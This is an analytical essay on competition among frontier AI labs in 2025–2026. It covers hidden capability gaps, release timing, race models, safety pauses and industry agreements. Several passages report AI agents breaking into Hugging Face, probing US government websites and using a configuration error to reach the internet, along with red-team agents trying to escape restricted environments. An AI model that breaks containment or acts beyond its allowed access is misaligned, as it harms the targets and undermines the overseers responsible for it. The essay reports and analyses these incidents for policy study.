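The best unreleased model was thus 6.9 points ahead of the best public one in November. Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, and at that rate the gap amounts to three or four months of progress. This gap is more than four times the one Anthropic reported for Model 2 in the summer. The September model also beat Fable 5.2, so when Anthropic released that record-setting model in November, it had already had a better one for about two months.

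These scores can't be compared directly with the ones from August. Mythos 5 scored 161.29 then, but its twin Fable 5 scores 169.9 on the new chart, presumably because Anthropic has since refitted the index. Subtracting Model 2's old score from the new model's would give a gap of 23.5 points, most of which would be meaningless.

An outsider can therefore conclude that Anthropic has a model in house that is substantially better than Fable 5.2 and is using it. 机器之心 reports Kaplan as saying that the unreleased model with the lowest loss is the most capable one deployed inside the company. Fable 5.2 was already a strong model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing it formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which took agents on an earlier internal model almost two weeks. A much larger successor is probably not close, since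 Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. These figures help show how fast Anthropic is moving, but they can't be converted into a capability gap.

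Google appears to have published neither loss figures nor internal scores for an unreleased Gemini model. After Anthropic's article came out, people online were calling on Google to do the same. The Cohen–Lenstra proof shows that Google's internal version of Gemini 4 can do serious mathematics with expert help. Google very likely has something better than Gemini 4 Neon, its best public model, because training the next model usually overlaps with selling the last one. But nothing it has disclosed shows whether the gap is two weeks or six months. The small improvement that Artificial Analysis found in Neon could mean either that Google's progress has slowed or that it is keeping a better model for itself.

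A company's silence doesn't show whether it is ahead or behind, because companies have kept quiet in both situations. Anthropic disclosed nothing about its September model's score until December, although the score would have impressed customers. Meta had reason to say little about Llama 4 Behemoth after previewing it in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the model because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. A leader may want to avoid helping rivals or alarming regulators, while a company that is behind may want to avoid embarrassment. Google may also just be stricter about what it publishes.

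Likelihood ratios show how little a lab's silence should change an outsider's estimate. Suppose an outsider gives a 20% chance that Google has a model a generation ahead of its public one, and thinks Google would stay silent 80% of the time if it had one and 90% of the time if it didn't. Silence then lowers the probability to 18%. If the 80% and 90% are swapped, silence raises it to 22%. The outsider would need to know a lot about how Google's executives think to justify a much bigger change in either direction.

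## How one company's release changes its rivals' schedules

A lab can keep details of an unreleased model from its rivals, but once it releases the model, they can buy access to it and study it. They may then move their own release dates, divert staff or computing power to a different project, copy a method, or change their safety requirements.

Only some of these reactions speed up progress in AI capabilities. If a company releases a finished model three weeks early, the public gets it sooner, but the best existing model is no better. Diverting staff speeds up one project and slows down the one they left. Copying a method improves the follower's models, but it advances the frontier only if the follower then improves on the original. Looser safety requirements can get a model trained or released sooner, while stricter ones usually take more time and computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI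 estimated that its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitored.

### What would show cause

Companies can release models close together without reacting to each other. They buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire from the same small group of researchers, so they tend to finish similar work at similar times.

Chance also produces near-coincidences. Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had together released a model every 51 days on average since AI agents became the main area of competition in 2025. If releases came at random at that rate, the probability that another would follow within a week of any given one would be

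$$1-e^{-7/51}\approx 13\%.$$

There are about seven releases a year at that rate, so we should expect roughly one such near-coincidence a year even if the companies ignored each other.

A better test compares the date a company had planned, before it knew about the rival's move, with the actual date. Because projects often run late, the test should also allow for the company's usual delay:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{actual date}-\text{planned date})-\text{usual delay}.$$

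Suppose a company's models usually come out 10 days later than planned, but after a rival's launch, one comes out 11 days early. The estimated effect of the launch is −11 − 10 = −21 days, so the company released the model three weeks sooner than it otherwise would have. The same comparison works for effects on staffing or safety rules, with the planned staffing or rules in place of the planned date.

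Outsiders can rarely do the full calculation, since companies seldom publish their planned dates. Leaked schedules and memos are the usual substitute.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had given the public very little access to it. According to CNBC, Google executives told staff two weeks after ChatGPT came out that the company had to be more cautious than a startup because wrong answers could damage its reputation. Yet on February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA, and it began giving the public access on March 21.

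The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to AI products. In January it described an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new products in 2023. Google also intended to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and to create a "green lane" for faster reviews of fairness and ethics.

No planned date for a public LaMDA chatbot is known, so the test can't measure the change in days. But Google had withheld the technology for well over a year and reversed that policy within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, and internal documents connect the reversal to ChatGPT. This is good evidence that ChatGPT led Google to release earlier, divert staff and loosen its requirements. None of these changes made LaMDA more capable. The haste also hurt Google, because Bard made a factual error in its first advertisement and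 Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

### OpenAI's code red

Three years later, OpenAI was the company under pressure. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and about two weeks later Sam Altman declared his own "code red" in a staff memo. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting, says he urged employees to improve ChatGPT at the expense of other projects, including advertising and a personal assistant. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays Products Amid Competitive Pressure* also lists personalized morning updates among those projects. It notes that Google and Anthropic had both released models that beat GPT-5 on some benchmarks, so Gemini 3 was probably not the only cause.

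The memo is strong evidence that OpenAI diverted effort, because it named the projects that would have to wait. It is much weaker evidence that competition sped up capability gains, since some of the improvements Altman wanted, such as a faster and more personalized ChatGPT, would not make the underlying model smarter. Futurism, citing a later Journal article, adds that OpenAI "may have to pause" its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to survive. If so, competition pulled people away from the company's most ambitious research.

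OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Six days earlier, The Verge had reported that OpenAI had moved the release up from later in December because of Gemini 3. The Journal reported that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, said that the code red had helped but was not the reason for releasing the model that week, and that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months.

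These accounts are compatible. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3 if it had already been working on the model for months, but it could have released it earlier because of Gemini 3. If the original date was in December, OpenAI moved it by 20 days at most. The case therefore supports one effect of a rival's release, an earlier launch, although the planned date comes from anonymous sources and OpenAI disputes the explanation.

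### The releases of 2026

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. At the average rate of one release every 51 days, the chance of a second release on the same day is only about 2%, so coincidence is a poor explanation. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic went 15 minutes early. That is the only documented change of plan, and it had no effect on the models' capabilities. One company may have heard about the other's planned launch and chosen the same day, but no published schedule shows this. The models were not built in response to each other's launch, since outside testers already had a checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24.

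Claude Mythos Preview gave rivals a different reason to react, because it was much better at hacking than public models. A week after its announcement on April 7, OpenAI offered vetted security teams GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests for legitimate security work. Fine-tuning an existing model can be quick, so this could have been a response. But OpenAI had started its trusted-access program for security work in February, and it may have planned the new version before Mythos was known. GPT-5.5 also came out in April, too soon for OpenAI to have trained it from scratch in response. Without the planned dates, outsiders can't tell whether Mythos changed the schedule for either release.

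The same is true of November 2026, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra no more than eight days after Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI had its own reason to release a model that month, since it needed a replacement for the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and had restarted training of its most advanced models on October 1. It might have moved GPT-6.2 Astra by a few days to spoil Anthropic's launch, but a much larger shift seems unlikely.

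The clearest response of 2026 came when a rumor prompted OpenAI to work on the Millennium problems. OpenAI had apparently planned no computing for that project, and it named the rumor as the cause. This is better evidence that a lab diverted resources than any pair of release dates.

### How methods spread after a release

Cloutier and colleagues describe competition as a repeating cycle. One lab completes promising research, uses it to train a strong model and sells the model widely. Other labs identify the advance, reverse-engineer it and reproduce it in their own models, and the gap closes until someone makes the next advance.

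Rivals can use the product to see which tasks it does well, how long it works on them, how many tokens it uses and when it calls outside tools. They also learn that the method works at scale, so they can risk more computing power on similar ideas. The details of training remain secret, so they have to rediscover those by experiment.

Distillation also gives the follower training data. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model while this was happening, one of the labs, MiniMax, switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Few other explanations fit such a quick change, so this is unusually good evidence that a release caused a rival to act. However, the evidence depends on Anthropic having identified the accounts correctly,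 and Anthropic is not a neutral source.

Employees who change jobs can bring knowledge that customers never see, such as which experiments failed. In 2025, Meta hired several researchers who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's new AI group. Meta's models were still somewhat behind the best in late 2026, so hiring these researchers was not enough to catch up.

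Methods can also spread before a release. Cloutier and colleagues point out that one of OpenAI's research papers and its hiring of Noam Brown, an expert on AI that plans ahead, were both early signs of reasoning models. They add that every major lab was publishing related research by mid-2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The labs that followed were partly copying o1 and partly finishing work they had already begun.

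SemiAnalysis ran models from each period on benchmarks typical of that period and measured how long open models took to match the early closed ones.

| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time followers take to catch up halves with each era. It fell to 56% of the earlier figure for Opus 4.5, which is roughly half, but only to 71% for GPT-5.2. By August 21, about ten weeks after Fable 5 came out, another open model, Kimi K3, had beaten Fable 5 on their combined score. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because public benchmarks are easy to train for. So the dates show when followers caught up on certain tests, and catching up in practical usefulness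 may take longer.

These times are also counted from release, when the leading lab has already had the method for a while. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days before the public got Fable 5. If a follower needs another 4.8 months after release, the leader has had the ability to itself, or nearly so, for about eight and a half months. A company that releases sooner gives up some of this head start. This is one way an earlier release can help other companies gain capabilities sooner, even if it adds nothing to the frontier.

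In late 2026, some people thought the trend had turned. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) believed Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, which were starting to fall behind. The commenter gave no measurements. SemiAnalysis's results run only to August, so they can't show whether this is true.

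### Pressure on testing

The best evidence that a rival's schedule has shortened safety testing is from 2024. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before the conference and that safety staff had only nine days to do their work and no time to double-check it.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days for evaluations that had taken months for GPT-4, and people familiar with the testing blamed competition. Such accounts are plausible, but they don't show how much time OpenAI would have allowed if it had no rivals. Automated tools also let testers do more in a day than they could in 2023.

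More frequent releases probably add to the pressure. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the average time between releases fell from 213 days in the first era they studied to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. A lab can test one model while it trains another, so testing time doesn't have to shrink in proportion. But when a serious problem appears late, the staff have less time to study it before work on the next model begins.

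Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its retired safety goals, warns that applying interpretability techniques (methods for examining a model's internal workings) to a new frontier model might not be finished before the model's initial release. The goal containing this warning also allowed an official to approve temporary internal use of a model before its alignment audit was complete. Anthropic doesn't mention rivals here, so this shows that release dates limit testing, but not that competition set those dates.

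### Safety policies that refer to rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both address competitors in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements in an area where a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

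The reasoning is that safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would stop 100 attacks a year, but a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and the people behind 90 of those attacks switch to it. OpenAI's safeguards now stop only 10 attacks, while burdening its customers just as much. The argument is much weaker for dangers inside the company, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make a model's escape from OpenAI's computers any less harmful.

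OpenAI may change the clause. It said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment.

According to Axios, Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safeguards. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. TIME reported that the new version called for a delay if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

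Both policies depend on facts the companies may not have. Anthropic can't be sure it leads if it doesn't know what unreleased models Google has. OpenAI can examine a rival's public model for weak safeguards, but it would struggle to confirm much about an unreleased one. A lab that wrongly believes it is behind could use these rules to move faster than it should.

### When one company holds back

Restraint might spread between companies as methods do. Dario Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few candidates do so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in that practice.

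Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He considers this a bad trade because even Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate. He also worries that candidates may name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance. Amodei gives no dates or company names, so nobody can apply the test to his examples.

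In summer 2026, one lab appeared to match a rival's restraint in training. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which Fortune (2026) reported was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks. Nolan (2026) observes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

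But both companies had the same reasons to stop. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic reported two incidents of its own late that month. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with prompting the pauses. Anthropic might well have paused even if OpenAI had carried on.

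The pauses were also limited. OpenAI stressed that its own was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products", and it released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later.

### OpenAI's September pause

By September, Altman had used a staff meeting to discuss coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) quoted him as accepting that a shift toward safety would mean giving something up. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company short of computing power may give up less by pausing if it can use some of the chips freed by the pause to serve customers, though there is no evidence that this influenced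 OpenAI.

OpenAI then stopped training its latest models without an agreement. It announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

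A month later, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gave a clearer account of what triggered the pause, reporting that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and training resumed on October 1.

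The restart came only six days after the announcement, but OpenAI didn't disclose it until October 23. For more than three weeks, a rival relying on public statements might have thought OpenAI's best models were still on hold. A rival that wanted to match the pause would have had to guess how long to wait.

Neither Anthropic nor Google is known to have paused in response. OpenAI later said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", a statement that *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes as part of its argument for shared rules. At 14 ECI points a year, six days of progress is only about 0.2 points. OpenAI probably lost more progress than that, because training may have stopped before the announcement and the new security rules continued to slow research afterwards.

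### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects. Anthropic also changed its safety requirements, and both changes should slow its progress on capabilities. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and he didn't present it as a response to OpenAI's pause. OpenAI's slower autumn may still have made the delay easier, since Anthropic risked losing less ground.

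OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence within hours, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Jakub Pachocki had proposed the main idea eight days earlier, so the response was less sudden than its timing suggests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also argues that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI proposed common rules but did not announce a delay of its own. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had predicted in October that OpenAI would struggle to get all the frontier developers to agree on how to slow down.

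Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points. But Anthropic's best unreleased model in November was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the company's internal index. Anthropic could release that model, or improve it with more post-training, while pretraining of its successor is delayed. Customers and rivals might therefore see no slowdown for months.

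A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the delay was no sacrifice, because Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on post-training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic has, unusually, given both the planned date and the new one, so outsiders could easily test the suspicion if they could confirm that pretraining had been due to start in November. METR's team had left the company by then, but internal schedules from before the decision would settle the question.

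## Does knowing a rival's position make a race safer?

Labs often act on guesses about each other, but better information would not necessarily make them less hasty. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race in which the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. Later models show that this result depends on assumptions that may not fit AI labs.

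### The race model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity toward the other teams. At $e=0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

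Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $D$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can let it win, which is worth $s(1-e)$ to the follower. Or the follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below $s-D$, which is worth almost $s-D$. Overtaking pays if

$$s-D>s(1-e),\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad s>\frac{D}{e}.$$

The leader can therefore afford safety of at most $D/e$, or complete safety if $D/e$ is 1 or more.

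With $D=0.3$ and $e=0.6$, the limit is 0.5. The follower then gets 0.2 by letting the leader win and can't get more by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the follower could get almost 0.4 by overtaking but only 0.28 by letting the leader win. With $e=1$, the limit falls to 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. Two equally capable teams would take no precautions.

### Why more information can raise the danger

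Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. The teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and $\mu$, and a high $\mu$ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity $e$ | Range of capability $\mu$ | Know nothing | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
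| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest in every row when the teams know nothing. In the first row, a team that knows nothing and lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by only half a percentage point. That gain is no bigger than the added risk, so the team keeps its safety at 1. If both teams know that they are nearly tied, the same small cut can decide the race, so each has a reason to choose a lower safety level than the other.

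But the last row shows that publishing capabilities can help teams that already know their own. A weak team that can't see its rival's capabilities takes large risks in case the rival is slightly stronger. If it could see that the rival was much weaker, it could be more careful.

The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first row become 60%, 67% and 67%. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. Their model does not include this effect.

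### What happens when luck matters

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace this rule with a probability. They write about states racing for military technology, but the mathematics is the same for companies. If two competitors have scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

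$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m(k_1-k_2)}},$$

where the $e$ is the usual mathematical constant, not enmity, and $m$ is the "decisiveness" of the race. With $m=6$, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. With $m=60$, the chance is more than 99%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high, above about $m=6$ in their main comparison. When capabilities are public, competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, but those who learn that they are close cut safety. Luck weakens the incentive to cut safety, because a small cut is no longer enough to win the race.

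In the model, two equally capable competitors choose a safety level of $2/(me)$, up to a maximum of 1, where $e$ is again enmity. With $e=1$, they choose 0.1 if $m$ is 20, 0.5 if $m$ is 4, and complete safety if $m$ is 2 or less, whereas without luck they would choose 0.

Nobody has measured $m$ for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search widely for something that works. Larger training runs with known methods fit the first description. But small leads in the market for models have not decided much so far. Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score for only days, and OpenAI stayed in business while it was second. A race to automate AI research might be far more decisive if the first lab to succeed could then keep increasing its lead. People who expect that have more reason to worry about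 labs watching each other closely.

### Other assumptions that matter

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, but in practice a lab that isn't leading can also cause an accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues count the loser's precautions too, competitors become less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If both competitors' precautions count equally, enmity is 1 and no competitor knows any capabilities, including its own, the formula gives a safety level half as high as when only the winner's precautions count.

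Models disagree about whether a large known gap between rivals makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it always does. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize an earlier version of a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's 2022 paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off from using a risky technology unless it catches up. Being told that it is far behind might therefore calm a commercial rival but make a hostile government gamble.

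These models also leave out the delay before rivals learn anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes it by assuming that a firm's internal capabilities become visible, profitable and risky only after a deployment lag. This fits AI labs fairly well for visibility but not for risk, because an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Mistaken beliefs about who is ahead

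The discussion so far has assumed that everyone's beliefs are correct, if incomplete. A false belief can start a race or make it much worse. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

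The atomic bomb is a similar case. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a German bomb seriously. In 1947 he said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

In the race model, such a mistake can greatly increase the risk of disaster. Suppose enmity is 0.6 and the leader is really 0.6 ahead, so it could choose complete safety and still win. If it thinks it is only 0.1 ahead, it will choose a safety level of about 0.17, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 83%. The leader wins either way, so it gains nothing from the added risk.

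Overconfidence can make a race safer. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead but thinks it is 0.6 ahead, and therefore chooses complete safety. A follower that knows about the mistake can overtake with a safety level of almost 0.7. The overconfident team loses, but the risk is about 30%, compared with 50% if it had known its true lead.

There are also historical cases in which learning a rival's true position started a race or secrecy prevented one. The United States underestimated the Soviet satellite program and gave its own a low priority until the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957. Four months later, the United States launched its first satellite. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to do the same. These cases fit the models, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the examples don't show which effect is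 more common.

False beliefs seem the more urgent problem for AI labs, because labs have so many rumors to react to. OpenAI put thousands of agents to work on the Millennium problems after hearing an exaggerated rumor. That effort produced a proof, but a lab that believed a similar rumor about a rival's automated researcher might drop some of its safety tests.

### Why silence doesn't mean weakness

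If false beliefs are dangerous, having every company reveal its position would help. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known economic argument that companies will do so voluntarily.

Suppose investors think a lab's unreleased model could add anything from 0 to 100 units to the lab's value, with every amount equally likely. If they value a silent lab's model at the average, 50, every lab with a model worth more than that will disclose its value. Investors then know that a silent lab's model is worth between 0 and 50, so they value it at 25, and labs with models worth more than 25 disclose too. This continues until only the lab with the worst model is silent, so investors can infer from a lab's silence that its model is weak.

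The argument requires that disclosure is credible and costs nothing. If disclosure helps competitors, it has a cost, $k$. A lab worth $v$ then gets $v-k$ if it discloses. If all labs below $v$ stay silent, investors value a silent lab at $v/2$. The lab that is indifferent between the two has

$$v-k=\frac{v}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=2k.$$

If disclosure costs 20, labs worth less than 40 stay silent. If it costs 50 or more, no lab gains by disclosing, so others learn nothing from a lab's silence.

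An AI lab can lose a lot by disclosing how well an unreleased model does, because a rival can respond by changing its own research or bringing forward a release. The loss probably grows with the lab's lead, since rivals learn the most about what works from the best lab's results. Strong labs may therefore have as much reason to keep quiet as weak ones, which helps explain why outsiders can infer so little from Google's silence about its unreleased models.

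A company's disclosures are also hard to verify because outsiders can't rerun tests on an unreleased model. The company could exaggerate its progress, as Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength. An independent evaluator could make a disclosure more credible, but wouldn't reduce what competitors learn from it.

### What an agreement to slow down needs

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that labs slow down together. The race model shows why labs might want to do this and why it is difficult.

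In the earlier example of two teams with $D=0.3$ and $e=0.6$, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.5, while the follower can expect 0.2. If both promised complete safety and kept to it, the leader would still win and both would gain, with payoffs of 1 and 0.4. But the follower could do even better by secretly breaking its promise, because it would win with a safety level of almost 0.7. The leader can foresee this, so it has little reason to keep its own promise.

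These teams already know each other's capabilities. They need reliable information about each other's precautions, early enough to respond. Even that won't help if enmity is 1, because the follower then gets nothing with or without the agreement and so has no reason to sign it.

Some agreements might need little checking. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing countries, where a country that races has a safety level of 0.85. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth $1-W$. If a disaster is worth 0, a country that breaks a joint pause can expect at most 0.85. It would do better to keep pausing whenever $W$ is below 0.15, even if it is sure to lose. This would apply to the labs' leaders only if they cared quite little about winning.

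Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei calls the first step the key to making any commitment verifiable and compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to that step alone. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

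Under such a system, rivals would need to know whether each lab had reached an agreed limit, whether it had the required safeguards before going further, and whether a paused training run was really paused. An evaluator could answer each question yes or no, so rivals wouldn't need to see each other's methods or test scores. Some information about capabilities would still leak, since a lab that asks to go past a limit reveals that it is close to it.

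Evaluators would also have to look for undisclosed training runs, since a run can take too small a share of a lab's spending to stand out in the accounts. And they would have to report much faster than OpenAI did when it resumed training in October.

The labs would also need to agree on what to measure. OpenAI has suggested pretraining loss, but Anthropic objects that it misses much of what makes models capable. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman as saying that discussing this measure could further the goals of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the labs had already signed.

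### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page accord on September 29, 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
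2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

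The third layer could provide some of the verification a slowdown needs, especially because it covers training as well as deployment. But in Mascellino's account, the auditors report to the company's own board, so competitors would know that a rival had hired an auditor but not what the auditor found. To support a joint slowdown, the accord would also need a limit and a way for the companies to tell each other whether they were keeping to it.

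### The antitrust suit

Telling each other such things may be illegal. Eleven days before the accord, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in a federal court in California. The subscribers allege that the companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade, by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want an injunction and triple damages.

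The plaintiffs base their case almost entirely on public statements. On September 12, Amodei wrote that some safety discussions between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

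They argue that customers pay for products that competition would have made better. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake or object to a company slowing down on its own. Any effective joint slowdown would affect customers this way, so the companies' best defense may be either that they never made a binding agreement or that the safety benefits justify it. The public statements show that the companies favored coordination, but not that anyone promised to delay a particular model.

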